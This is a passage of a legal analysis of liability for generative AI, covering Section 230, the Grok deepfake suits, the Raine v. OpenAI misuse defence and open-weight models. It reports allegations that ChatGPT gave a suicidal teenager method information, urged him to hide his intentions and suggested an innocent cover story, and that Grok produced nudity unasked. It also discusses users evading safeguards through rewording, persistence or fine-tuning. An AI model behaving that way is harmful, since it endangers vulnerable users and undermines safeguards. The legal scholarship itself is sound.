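*Bouck* had a predecessor in *Forrest v. Meta*, decided in June 2024. The Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest sued over cryptocurrency advertisements that impersonated him, and Judge Casey Pitts refused to dismiss the case because the parties disagreed about how much Meta's software determined the finished advertisements' appearance. *Forrest* goes further than *Bouck* in one respect, because Pitts accepted that optimising an advertisement's appearance might be enough to lose the immunity, even if the software wrote none of the false claims. *Ryan v. X Corp.*, from the same district and year, is of little help because it concerned a platform's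 decision to suspend accounts, not anything a model wrote.

Baran and colleagues think Seeborg went further than he needed to. He could have held that Meta materially contributed to the swindlers' advertisements, but he described some of the content as Meta's own creation. They see a large practical difference, because a plaintiff who accuses Meta of helping a fraud has to prove that it knew about the fraud, while one who sues for false advertising under federal trademark law doesn't have to prove intent if Meta created the advertisement.

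As of early December 2026, no federal appeals court appears to have ruled on whether Section 230 covers the output of a generative model. The closest recent decision is the Ninth Circuit's in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026), where refugees alleged that Facebook's algorithm had promoted violent posts in Myanmar that human users had written.

### The accusation against Marta Olsen

The table shows how the material contribution test would apply to the invented examples about Olsen if she sued a company that hosts the model.

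| What the user does | What the model adds | Is the company immune? | How settled is the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks who Olsen is | The whole accusation | Probably not | No appellate ruling, but little serious disagreement |
| Asks what she stole | The sum, the date, the newspaper article | Probably not | *Bouck* is close, but only a trial ruling |
| Pastes in notes accusing her of theft | Tone, order, perhaps new details | For the notes, probably; for new details, probably not | Open |
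| Has the model repeat a sentence | Nothing, or only lettering | Probably | Well settled for websites, untested for models |
| Fine-tunes a hosted model on false articles | Depends on how closely it follows them | Unclear | Open |

When a customer asks an open question, the company can only argue that the accusation came from the websites in the training data. That would be a good argument if the model quoted a website, as Google's search results did in *O'Kroley*, but it fails if no website accused Olsen of anything, because then no one else provided the accusation. A service that searches the web may quote one page accurately and combine two others into a false statement, so a court would have to compare the answer with its sources, as the Munich judges did with Google's Overview.

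The leading request is slightly better for the company because the customer introduced the theft. But the output added a sum, a date and a newspaper, and these details make the accusation more believable and more damaging. Similarly, in the Reuters experiment, Meta's tool added a promise to the journalist's idea of weekly returns.

The notes are the hardest case. If they state that Olsen took $4,000 from the till and the model turns them into a news report, the user supplied every defamatory claim, and under *Jones* the company should be immune. Olsen could reply, citing *Forrest*, that the professional style made readers believe the story, much as a better-looking advertisement brings in more victims. The argument from *Jones* is stronger in a defamation case, because the false accusation, not the style, makes the report unlawful. But if the notes record only that money went missing, and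 the report names Olsen as the thief, the model has added the accusation, in effect deleting the "not" in Kozinski's example. The Munich test leads to the same answer.

The company is most likely to keep its immunity when the model repeats the user's text verbatim. Goldman reads *Bouck* as withdrawing the protection from new material, but not from text that a model copies from the user or from its index. The user's own sentence on the poster is copied text. If the user has the model continue the sentence and it adds that the person was arrested, the company should keep its immunity for the theft claim and lose it for the arrest claim. Juries may find it hard to separate the damage caused by each claim, but the *Roommates* court divided a single web page in the same way.

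Fine-tuning hardly resembles anything in the older cases. If a customer trains a hosted model on false articles about Olsen and the model later repeats them to a stranger, the company can argue that the information came from another provider, the customer. That argument is weaker if the model invents a second, similar theft. A judge would have to decide whether the invented accusation "comes from" the articles even though it does not appear in them, and no American court seems to have faced that question.

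### The lawsuits over Grok

Sexual deepfakes fit the test more easily than text in one respect, because the model draws the nudity, which is the unlawful part. xAI can argue that the user requested the nudity. But the scammers in *Bouck* had requested deceptive advertisements too, and Seeborg did not think the request made Meta's sentences theirs.

An anonymous South Carolina woman began the American class action over Grok on 23 January 2026 with her complaint in *Doe v. X.AI Corp* (2026). Some of its allegations seem designed to show that xAI did more than carry out users' requests. The complaint alleges that Grok's "spicy" mode almost always undressed women from the waist up, even if the user had not asked for nudity. In August 2025, a reporter asked for images of Taylor Swift without asking for her to be undressed, and Grok produced topless videos. xAI's published instructions to the model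 included the words "no restrictions on adult sexual content". Grok also posted edited pictures on X from its own account when users tagged it, so the user was often not the one who published them.

If those allegations are true, the Taylor Swift videos are the clearest case against immunity, because the user supplied neither the nudity nor a request for it. Even when users asked for what they got, as most did, Doe has a stronger argument than Sarah Jones did. The gossip site's operator only encouraged his users and chose which of their accusations to publish, while Grok produced the content Doe complains about.

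Doe's lawyers can also argue that Section 230 does not cover her claim of careless design, because the statute applies only when a claim treats the company as a publisher or speaker. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents sued over a Snapchat feature that displayed a driver's speed, after their sons had died in a car travelling at more than 100 miles an hour. The Ninth Circuit held that Snap was not immune because the parents were suing over the design of a product. Doe alleges that xAI failed to filter sexual material out of its training data, test the model properly, screen prompts or check finished pictures, precautions she says its competitors take. But in *Doe v. Grindr* (2025), the same court held that Section 230 barred a boy's claims about the design of a dating app, because they were really about what other users had communicated. The harm to Doe is the picture itself, so her design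 claim is safest if the picture counts as xAI's own content.

The September ruling reported by Law360 kept the class action in California but did not settle whether xAI is immune. In March, three Tennessee teenagers filed another suit in California over sexual images of them as minors. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, expected that suit to test the limits of Section 230.

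Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's AI companies, which now belong to his company SpaceX, on 23 November 2026, accusing them of misleading consumers about Grok's safeguards (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). Oregon also argues that offering Grok with such poor safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice. X's safety team replied that users had deliberately bypassed the protections.

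The states' main claim should avoid Section 230 because a company's promise about its own safeguards is not information from another provider, no matter who wrote the prompts. The Ninth Circuit allowed such a claim in *Estate of Bride v. Yolo Technologies* (2024), where the company behind an anonymous messaging app had promised to reveal bullies' identities but did not. But the claim has to be about a real promise. In *Suddeth*, the advisers also accused Meta of misrepresenting the safety of its platforms, and Seeborg treated this as a claim that Meta had failed to warn people about other people's fraud. Section 230 bars that kind of claim.

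The law firm Crowell argues in *The Pipe, Not the Posts* that when a platform loses Section 230 protection because it added the content itself, the First Amendment should protect that content as the platform's expression. The firm concedes that a recent decision casts doubt on this argument, Judge Edward Davila's refusal on 5 August 2026 to block a California law that restricts addictive feeds for children. Even if the argument succeeded, it would not help companies much with deepfakes of children or knowing fraud, since the First Amendment protects neither.

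### Bills in Congress

Congress could settle the question by amending the statute. In June 2023 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill to remove Section 230 immunity for any claim involving a service's "use or provision" of generative AI. Hawley tried to pass it without a recorded vote that December, but Senator Ted Cruz objected.

That wording would remove immunity much more broadly than *Bouck*. The company in the poster example would lose its immunity because it provides generative AI, even though the model only repeated the user's sentence. A social network might also lose immunity for a user's libellous post if its software had used a language model to translate the post. The bill would make the law simpler for victims, but immunity in these cases would not depend on who supplied the harmful part.

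The Deepfake Liability Act, which Representatives Celeste Maloy and Jake Auchincloss introduced in late 2025, is narrower. It would amend the definition of an information content provider and make a platform's immunity depend on reasonable efforts to prevent and remove sexual deepfakes and cyberstalking. A company in xAI's position would then have to show what precautions it took, which is close to the view that responsibility follows control. The bill would do little for Olsen, because an ordinary false sentence harmed her reputation. The White House proposal to limit state penalties for third parties' misuse of AI would not change the definition either, so courts would still have to apply the 1996 text to her claim.

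## When a user's misuse relieves the company of liability

A company that has no immunity can still argue that it is not liable because the user misused its model. Makers of cars, machines and chemicals have relied on this misuse defence for decades. OpenAI raised it in November 2025 against the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The defence does not work when a customer uses a chatbot as its maker intended, for example by asking who Marta Olsen is.

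### What misuse can prove

The American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and law professors, publishes influential summaries of American law called Restatements. In its 1998 volume on product liability, it explained that misuse can bear on whether a product was defective, on what caused the injury, and on how to divide the blame.

A folding chair illustrates all of these. The maker has to design it to be reasonably safe in any use it can foresee, so its collapse under a parked car doesn't show a defect. If the chair has a defective hinge and a man throws it at his neighbour, the hinge did not cause the neighbour's injury. But if he tips back on two legs, despite a label warning against it, and the hinge breaks, then the hinge and his own carelessness both contributed to his fall.

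The maker owes nothing for the crushed chair or the injured neighbour. For the fall, most states would only reduce the man's compensation.

California, where the Raines sued, makes it hard for a company to win outright. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a design is defective if the product is less safe than ordinary consumers would expect in a foreseeable use, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. According to the state's standard jury instructions, a company that blames misuse must prove that the misuse was so extraordinary that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it, and that the misuse should therefore count as the sole cause of the harm. In some other states, the victim must prove the use was foreseeable. Since January 2026, California has also barred companies from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously, but they may still dispute foreseeability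 and blame other people.

Courts can apply these rules to software one feature at a time. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) explains that a judge can ask whether a particular feature resembles the warnings and safeguards that product law already covers, without deciding whether software in general is a product. That inquiry includes foreseeable misuse.

### What a maker must foresee

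Whether misuse relieves a company of liability depends on what a reasonable maker would expect people to do with the product, including foolish things it never wanted them to do. In *Moran v. Fabergé* (1975), a teenage girl poured cologne on a burning candle to scent it, and the cologne caught fire and burned her teenage friend. Fabergé argued that nobody could have predicted this, but Maryland's highest court restored a jury's verdict against the company. It was enough that Fabergé could foresee its cologne coming near a flame in somebody's home, even if it could not foresee a girl scenting a candle, and a warning on the bottle would have cost very little.

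In *Daniell v. Ford Motor Co.* (1984), a woman shut herself in the boot of her car during a suicidal crisis, changed her mind, and could not get out for nine days. She sued Ford, arguing that the boot should have had an inside release. A federal judge in New Mexico ruled for Ford, finding that the company could not have foreseen anyone using a boot to attempt suicide, and that a warning would probably not have deterred someone who meant to do it.

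The results differ partly because the judges described the accidents differently. If the New Mexico judge had asked whether Ford could foresee a person trapped in a boot, the answer would surely have been yes. Several children had died that way, and since September 2001 federal rules have required a release inside the boots of new cars. The same problem arises with chatbots. A company will say it could not foresee a particular teenager giving false reasons for his questions over several months, while his family will say the company could easily foresee a distressed teenager talking to a chatbot about suicide.

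### When the user commits a crime

When the user hurts someone else, the company can argue that the crime was a superseding cause, a later act so independent and unexpected that the law no longer holds anyone responsible for what came before it. After the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, the buildings' owner sued companies that had made ordinary fertiliser products used in the bomb, arguing that they should have sold a safer version. A federal appeals court ruled for the makers in *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999) because the products were safe for farmers and the bombers had deliberately turned them into an explosive.

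A company can still be liable for harm caused by someone else's crime if the risk of that kind of crime is what made the company's conduct careless. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station had offered a prize to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around the city. Two teenagers racing to find him forced another motorist off the road, killing him. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station because reckless driving was the danger its contest had created.

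A federal court in Florida now has to consider how these arguments apply to ChatGPT. In a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A victim's widow, who says ChatGPT helped plan the attack, replies that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company either (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

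OpenAI can compare itself to the fertiliser makers, who sold a useful product to everyone and had no reason to suspect a particular buyer. The victims' best answer is that a fertiliser company doesn't see its customer build the bomb, whereas a host's computers process every message while the user is planning. But software can process a message without understanding it, and a host with hundreds of millions of users would report many innocent people if its software treated every disturbing question as a plot. The case for liability is much stronger if the gunman stated his intentions plainly than if he asked questions that a hunter or a novelist might ask.

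The case against the company is stronger still if someone had already warned it. In April 2026 an anonymous woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and that it had fed his delusions about her. Judge Harold Kahn temporarily ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). In what appears to be the same case, the plaintiff's *Complaint* (2026) lists negligent entrustment as the first claim. Negligent entrustment is giving something dangerous to someone the giver should know is likely to misuse it, such as lending a car to a drunk person. The company can't use misuse as a defence to this claim in the ordinary way, because the likelihood of misuse is the reason for holding it liable.

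Another lawsuit concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that Judge Richard Seeborg let the suit continue in April. He decided only that related state cases would not resolve all the claims, so his ruling doesn't help predict how courts will treat causation.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a high school student in California, began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024. He died on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August.

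The *First Amended Complaint* alleges that Adam began to confide suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT in late 2024. It also alleges that ChatGPT eventually gave him information about methods, urged him to hide his intentions from his family, and offered to draft a farewell note.

The Raines blame these answers on how OpenAI designed GPT-4o, the model he used. They say the company built it to prolong conversations and gave it a memory for intimate details, a human-like manner and a tendency to agree with the user. They also describe two changes to the instructions that OpenAI publishes for its models. ChatGPT had originally refused to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI instead told the model to give users who raised the subject space to feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation". OpenAI still forbade it to encourage self-harm. In February 2025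 the company took self-harm off its list of disallowed content and asked the model to take extra care.

The Raines say Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 in April. That fits their theory that the changes drew him in, but his worsening state of mind could also explain it. In the original complaint, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they said OpenAI's monitoring system had flagged more than 200 of his mentions of suicide and that ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times. They also complained that the company blocked requests for copyrighted material but did not stop these conversations.

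In October 2025, the family amended its complaint to accuse OpenAI of intentional misconduct instead of reckless indifference. The family's lawyers said this could increase the damages, as Ostrovsky (2025) reported in *Time*.

In its answer, filed in late November, OpenAI denied the allegations in general terms and pleaded lack of causation, misuse, comparative fault and Section 230, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen’s Suicide*. The company wrote that, if anything could be called a cause, Adam had caused or contributed to the harm by his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT" (quoted in full in Tangermann's *OpenAI Says Boy’s Death Was His Own Fault for Using ChatGPT Wrong*). It added that the harm might be due to him "in whole or in part", so it can argue either that his conduct defeats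 the claim or that it reduces the compensation.

In support, OpenAI cited its terms, which require parental consent for users under 18 and prohibit using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. Booth (2025) reported in *ChatGPT firm blames boy’s suicide on ‘misuse’ of its technology* that the company also cited a clause telling users not to rely on output as their only source of information. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had avoided warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions. It also said that he had experienced suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT and had found information about suicide elsewhere.

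The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response "disturbing". Tangermann reports that Edelson accused OpenAI of blaming Adam for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act". Edelson also said the company had no explanation for what ChatGPT wrote in the last hours of Adam's life.

Neither side disputes that Adam talked to ChatGPT about suicide or that it sometimes referred him to help, but they agree on little else. His parents say he could easily get past the warnings. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the family's quotations were "selective portions of his chats that require more context", but did not call them false. It gave the court the transcripts under seal. Anyone can check the wording of OpenAI's published instructions, but the company has not admitted that it changed them to keep users talking, or that the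 changes contributed to his death.

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on OpenAI's misuse defence. Judge Stephen Murphy's ruling of 3 February 2026, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), dealt only with procedure. He grouped *Raine* with 11 other cases against OpenAI and put all twelve on hold until a single trial judge could take charge. OpenAI had supported the grouping, and the Raines had opposed it. The plaintiffs' allegations range from reinforcing delusions to endorsing suicidal thoughts, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), so a ruling on one user's conduct may not fit the other cases.

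OpenAI also says that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). If the court agreed, the Raines could lose their strict liability claims. They would still have their negligence claims, and foreseeability matters for those too.

### Broken terms and ignored warnings

OpenAI's argument from its terms has some merit. Adam's use broke a rule about the danger that killed him. A company can't supervise its customers, and written rules are one of the few ways it can tell them what a product is not for. An older Restatement, from 1965, says that a seller who gives a warning may assume that users will read and follow it.

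But foreseeability depends on what people are likely to do, even if they have promised not to do it. In *LeBouef v. Goodyear* (1980), a man who had been drinking drove a new Mercury Cougar at over 100 miles an hour. A tyre came apart and he died. Ford's owner's manual said that sustained driving above 90 required high-speed tyres, but not that this car lacked them. A federal appeals court held Ford liable for the inadequate warning, since it had sold a powerful car with young drivers in mind and should have expected some of them to speed. A use can be foreseeable even when it is illegal, so breaking a website's terms is unlikely to make a use unforeseeable.

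OpenAI had good reason to expect such breaches. In 2024, 26 per cent of American teenagers told the Pew Research Center that they had used ChatGPT for schoolwork, twice the previous year's share, and some of them were bound to bring it other problems. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which would be more than a million people. That estimate came after Adam's death, but OpenAI had already instructed the model in May 2024 on how to handle such conversations.

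OpenAI's terms forbade users to use ChatGPT for self-harm but, according to the Raines, OpenAI told the model to keep talking to people who brought up self-harm. Those instructions undermine the terms, because a teenager who gets a sympathetic reply has little reason to think he is breaking a rule. The terms may not bind him as a contract either, because California lets minors cancel most contracts and lets the heirs of a minor who has died cancel them for him. OpenAI could still cite the terms as a warning.

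The referrals to crisis services are better evidence for OpenAI, because Adam received them while he was talking about suicide. A jury could conclude that the safeguards were working and he was determined to ignore them, or that the system had detected the danger a hundred times and OpenAI had arranged no further response. The number of referrals means little without the transcripts. If Adam was having hundreds of chats a day by April, a hundred referrals over seven months may have been a small part of what he read, and a referral does much less good if the next answer contains the information he asked for.

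The 1998 Restatement adds that a warning doesn't excuse a dangerous design if the maker could reasonably have removed the danger. The Raines say that ChatGPT should have refused, as it once did. OpenAI can reasonably answer that a refusal might leave a desperate person alone, and that a sympathetic reply might persuade them to get help. That is a good reason to keep talking, but it doesn't justify giving information about suicide methods, which a model can withhold while continuing the conversation.

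### Safeguards as proof that the company saw it coming

Companies cite their safeguards to show that they behaved responsibly, but those safeguards also make it hard for them to say they did not foresee the misuse. A company that trains a model to refuse questions about self-harm expects people to ask them. Similarly, xAI can hardly argue that it did not foresee sexual deepfakes, since it says that Grok refused some of Terry Harwood's requests for them.

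A rival company that took no precautions cannot avoid liability by saying it never thought of the danger, because courts ask what a reasonable company would have foreseen.

A company that foresees a misuse may still avoid liability if its safeguards show that it took every reasonable precaution, but it can't also claim that the misuse was unforeseeable. In *Raine*, OpenAI would do better to defend the quality of its safeguards than to insist that nobody could have predicted what Adam did.

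American courts generally don't let victims use safeguards that a company added after an accident to prove that it was careless before, because this might discourage companies from adding them. But in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court held that the state's version of this rule does not cover strict liability. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued. The Raines may therefore be able to use those controls as evidence for their strict liability claims, though not to prove negligence.

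### Persistence and deception

Some users get past a safeguard without pretending anything, by repeating a request or continuing a conversation for hours. Since the software picks words partly at random, a request that fails once may succeed when repeated. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. A company that knows this can't easily call a long conversation misuse, especially if it designed the product to encourage long conversations.

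The company has a better argument when the user deceives the model. A user who invents an innocent purpose probably knows that the model is supposed to refuse, and the lie makes the danger harder for the model to detect. *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980) is a strong precedent for companies. A factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine to make its products more easily, and the machine injured a young worker's hand. There was evidence that the maker knew what the factory was doing. New York's highest court still ruled for the maker, because the maker had sold the machine with a working gate and was not responsible for a customer destroying that gate, even if this was foreseeable.

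The precedent is less helpful if the safeguard was easy to defeat. The factory had to cut through a physical barrier, whereas a chatbot's user may need only a plausible sentence. Rewording a request also doesn't alter the model the company built. A court would therefore have to ask how hard the safeguard was to defeat before deciding how much the deception mattered. The company has a weak misuse defence if the user's first excuse worked even after they had plainly stated their intent, and a good one if it took weeks of skilled effort to defeat a safeguard that stopped almost everyone else.

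It is also unclear in *Raine* whose idea the deception was. Kashmir Hill reported in *The New York Times* in August 2025 that ChatGPT had suggested the kind of innocent purpose Adam later gave. If the transcripts confirm this, OpenAI will struggle to present his excuse as a trick it could not have expected.

A user's deception does less to relieve the company of liability when the victim is someone else. The people in the pictures that Harwood allegedly made deceived nobody, and they can argue that the safeguards were meant to stop determined users like him.

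### Users who are young or in crisis

A jury would compare Adam's conduct with that of a reasonable 16-year-old of similar intelligence and experience, which is a lower standard than an adult would face. His age also affects what OpenAI should have foreseen, because teenagers are more likely than adults to break rules and test limits. In *Garcia*, the lack of an age check was one of the alleged defects. OpenAI's best reply is that it required parental consent and that parents are better placed than a software company to know what their child is doing. That reply is weaker if the company let children open accounts without checking for consent.

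A mental health crisis makes causation harder to judge. American courts have traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the chain of causation. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court held that a negligent defendant is liable only if the negligence caused a mental condition in which the person could not control the suicidal impulse. It accepted liability more readily when the defendant had intended to cause serious mental distress and that distress was a substantial factor in the suicide. The Raines changed their allegation from recklessness to intentional misconduct, which may help them under this rule. They would still have to prove that OpenAI intended to cause users serious distress, which is different from designing a product to keep them talking.

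OpenAI can also cite *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988). The California Supreme Court held that pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man had no legal duty to prevent his death. It distinguished them from hospitals, which have patients in their care, and worried that a broader duty would discourage people from offering help. This concern is also serious for chatbots, because a company afraid of lawsuits might have its model stop talking to anyone who sounded unhappy, including people who have nobody else to talk to.

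The Raines' strongest answer is that they accuse OpenAI of more than failing to save their son. They say its product gave him practical help and talked him out of seeking help from his family, which the pastors did not do. They can add that the safeguards were meant to prevent self-harm. In *Cowan v. Doering* (1988), New Jersey's highest court did not let a hospital blame a suicidal patient for injuring herself, because the hospital had a duty to protect her from doing so. To use that reasoning, the Raines would first have to show that OpenAI owed Adam a comparable duty, even though a chatbot is not a hospital. If they did, the suicidal thoughts he had before using ChatGPT would not help OpenAI much, because he would be the kind of person it had a duty to protect.

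### The states' lawsuits

The attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI separately on 14 October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that their main accusation is that the company made unfounded claims about safety. They allege that its products promoted, assisted with or failed to discourage violence and suicide. A user whom a chatbot assists or fails to discourage has usually raised the subject, so the states evidently don't think that a user's request excuses the company. They also argue that some safeguards are easy to get round.

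In a product liability case, that last point would help show that evasion was foreseeable. In a case about misleading claims, it helps show that the claims were untrue. A parent who believed ChatGPT was safe for a child was misled if the child could easily get past the safeguards, no matter what the child typed. OpenAI can answer that promising safeguards is not promising that nobody will ever defeat them, so the exact wording of its claims will matter.

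The Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI and Altman in June under the state's consumer protection statute and the common law. *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that a federal judge returned the case to state court in September. Florida can generally seek penalties for a deceptive claim without proving that the claim injured a particular person, which leaves little room for a misuse defence. The defence could still matter to the state's common-law claims if they require proof that OpenAI, not the user, caused the harm.

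## How responsibility differs between hosted and downloadable models

After the Raines sued, OpenAI could add parental controls to ChatGPT because it runs the model on computers it controls. A developer that publishes its model's weights can also release a safer version, but people who downloaded the old one can keep using it, and the developer usually doesn't know who they are.

If responsibility follows control, the developer of a downloadable model seems less responsible than the developer of a hosted one, because it can do little about a copy on someone else's computer. But it chose to give up that control and could foresee some of what people would do with the copies. Courts have hardly begun to decide which matters more.

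### Control before and after release

Before release, developers of hosted and downloadable models have the same options. They can keep dangerous material out of the training data, attack the model in tests, train it to refuse some requests, or decide not to offer it. Their options differ once other people start using the model. The table shows who can act at that point.

| After release | Developer hosts the model | Another company hosts open weights | User runs a downloaded copy |
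|---|---|---|---|
| Filter requests and answers | Developer | Host | User |
| Keep records of use | Developer | Host | User |
| Suspend a customer | Developer | Host | Nobody |
| Replace a faulty model | Developer, for everyone | Host, for its own customers | User |

A host can also act on complaints. When the Dutch foundation Offlimits wrote to xAI about Grok, the company could test the feature and change it the same day. A person who complains about a downloaded model may get only a promise about the next version. The developer can ask the websites that distribute the weights to remove them, but that only stops new downloads from those sites.

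The developer of a downloadable model has to get more right before release. A host can launch with a mediocre filter, see what gets past it and improve it. Anyone with the necessary skill can remove the safeguards in a downloadable model, so its developer can't count on them lasting.

The lack of supervision over downloaded models also has benefits. A doctor can summarise patients' notes on her own computer without sending them to an AI company, and a researcher can study a model without asking permission. The company has no records of this use, which protects the patients' privacy but makes it harder for a lawyer to build a case when someone is injured.

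### When the developer isn't the host

A company that hosts somebody else's open-weight model has nearly all the powers of one that hosts its own. An order like the one in Amsterdam would be effective against it, because it can filter pictures no matter who trained the model. The Munich court's reasoning in *GEMA* applies more to the developer, because the developer, not the host, chose the training data and architecture. So a victim has a better case against the developer when suing over authorship, and against the host when suing over missing precautions.

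Minnesota's nudification ban, which a federal appeals court has put on hold, applies to anyone who "owns or controls" the service or program. A host clearly controls its service, but it is much less clear whether a developer still "owns" a program running on someone else's computer.

A host that sells fine-tuning trains the customised model and keeps its weights, so it can inspect the customer's examples, test the finished model and leave its filters on. The host can't be expected to know that a customer's articles accusing Marta Olsen of theft are invented, but it could reasonably be expected to notice thousands of sexual pictures of children among the examples.

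Many businesses build products on a model that another company hosts. Suppose a pharmacy chain uses one for the chat window on its website. The pharmacy writes the instructions and knows its customers are ill, while the host sees only text and can't easily tell a patient's question from a student's. But if the model keeps getting a dose wrong, the pharmacy can't retrain it. Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, observe that the company dealing with the user may lack the "knowledge, technological capacity or power to offer a remedy". They favour joint liability for systems that companies keep updating, since fixing a fault may take both the developer and the business.

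### Altered products and component parts

American product law has long dealt with makers that cannot see what happens to their products after sale. Under the Restatement of 1965, a seller is strictly liable only if the product reaches the user "without substantial change in the condition in which it is sold". States disagree about whether a maker is liable when it could have foreseen the change. In *Robinson*, the moulding machine case, New York's highest court held that foreseeability made no difference. In *Soler v. Castmaster* (1984), which concerned an altered die-casting machine, New Jersey's highest court held that a maker can remain liable if the alteration was foreseeable and a defect in the original design contributed to the injury.

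New York has since narrowed its own rule. The forklift in *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986) had an overhead guard that its owner could easily remove. The court let the injured worker's claim continue because there was evidence that the maker had deliberately built the forklift to be usable without the guard. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a meat grinder injured a teenage grocery worker after his employer had removed its guard. The court held that a maker may have to warn people not to use a machine without its guard, even when the guard's removal defeats a claim about the machine's design.

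The developer of an open model will say that it is like the moulding machine's maker, because it released a model with working safeguards and somebody else removed them. That comparison is weaker if the developer's licence invites users to change the model and its website explains how to fine-tune it. The developer then looks more like the forklift's maker, although general permission to alter a product isn't permission to remove a particular guard.

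The rule on components matters when somebody builds the model into another product. Under the 1998 Restatement, the maker of a component is liable if the component itself is defective and causes the harm. The maker is also liable if it took a substantial part in fitting the component into the finished product and doing so made that product defective. Otherwise, the maker of the finished product is responsible for its design.

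Patients with failed jaw implants sued DuPont, which had supplied the Teflon in them, because the implants' maker, Vitek, had gone bankrupt. A federal appeals court ruled for DuPont in 1996 because Teflon was safe in many other uses and DuPont had not designed the implants. A general-purpose model also has many uses that its developer never hears about. But unlike Teflon, a model can give advice, and one that recommends something dangerous in answer to an ordinary question may be defective before anyone builds it into a product. A developer whose engineers help a customer design an app also loses the part of DuPont's defence that rested on not having designed the product.

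Strict liability applies to businesses that sell or otherwise commercially distribute products, even if they give them away, as with free samples. A company that releases model weights for free to attract customers to its paid services might therefore be subject to it, while a student who publishes a model as a hobby would not be. Either can be sued for negligence. Section 230 immunity is harder to apply to a downloaded model running on a private computer than to a hosted one, because it protects services that give people access to a server.

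### Three users of one open-weight model

Suppose a company publishes a language model that it has trained to warn people about household chemicals. Anna, Ben and Carl each download it. In each case, the model recommends combining two cleaning products, the mixture gives off poisonous gas, and somebody ends up in hospital.

Anna runs a downloaded model unchanged and asks how to clear a blocked drain. She follows the advice and is injured. The developer can't blame an alteration or a host, because there was neither, and any defect in the model was present at release. The developer can't correct Anna's copy, but that doesn't explain why the model was dangerous in the first place. Anna still has to prove that a reasonable design would have prevented the answer. She also has to persuade the court that a model's advice is different from the mushroom encyclopedia in *Winter*, whose publisher was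 not liable for its contents.

Ben owns a cleaning firm. He fine-tunes the model on his work instructions so that it gives customers short answers, and it stops mentioning dangerous combinations of cleaning products. A customer is hurt. Ben had a lawful purpose and didn't mean to weaken the model's safeguards. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning can weaken safeguards even when the examples are harmless, so a developer can now foresee this. In a state that follows New Jersey's approach, the customer may have a claim against the developer if the original design was also defective. The developer's best defense is that it had no part in building the finished assistant and only Ben could test it.

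The customer's strongest claim against the developer is probably failure to warn. The developer can easily tell people to repeat the safety tests after fine-tuning, and a small business may not know that fine-tuning a model to give short answers can make those answers less safe. If the developer gave a clear warning and Ben ignored it, Ben should bear most of the responsibility.

Carl deliberately removes the safeguards and uses the model to plan an attack on his neighbour. Under *Robinson* the developer should win. Even in a state that considers foreseeable alterations, a court may well treat Carl's crime as a superseding cause. A warning would have been useless because Carl intended the harm. The neighbour's remaining argument is that publishing the model was careless because people like Carl were bound to exist. That argument is weak when the labels on the bottles already list which products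 are dangerous together, but it would be stronger if the model had supplied expert knowledge that Carl couldn't have got elsewhere.

If Carl then puts his altered version online, he becomes a supplier himself. A stranger who is injured while using it has a good claim against him, but can collect damages only if Carl can be found and has money.

### Who counts as a manufacturer in the EU

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853) applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. A 1985 directive still governs older products. Under both, a victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not fault.

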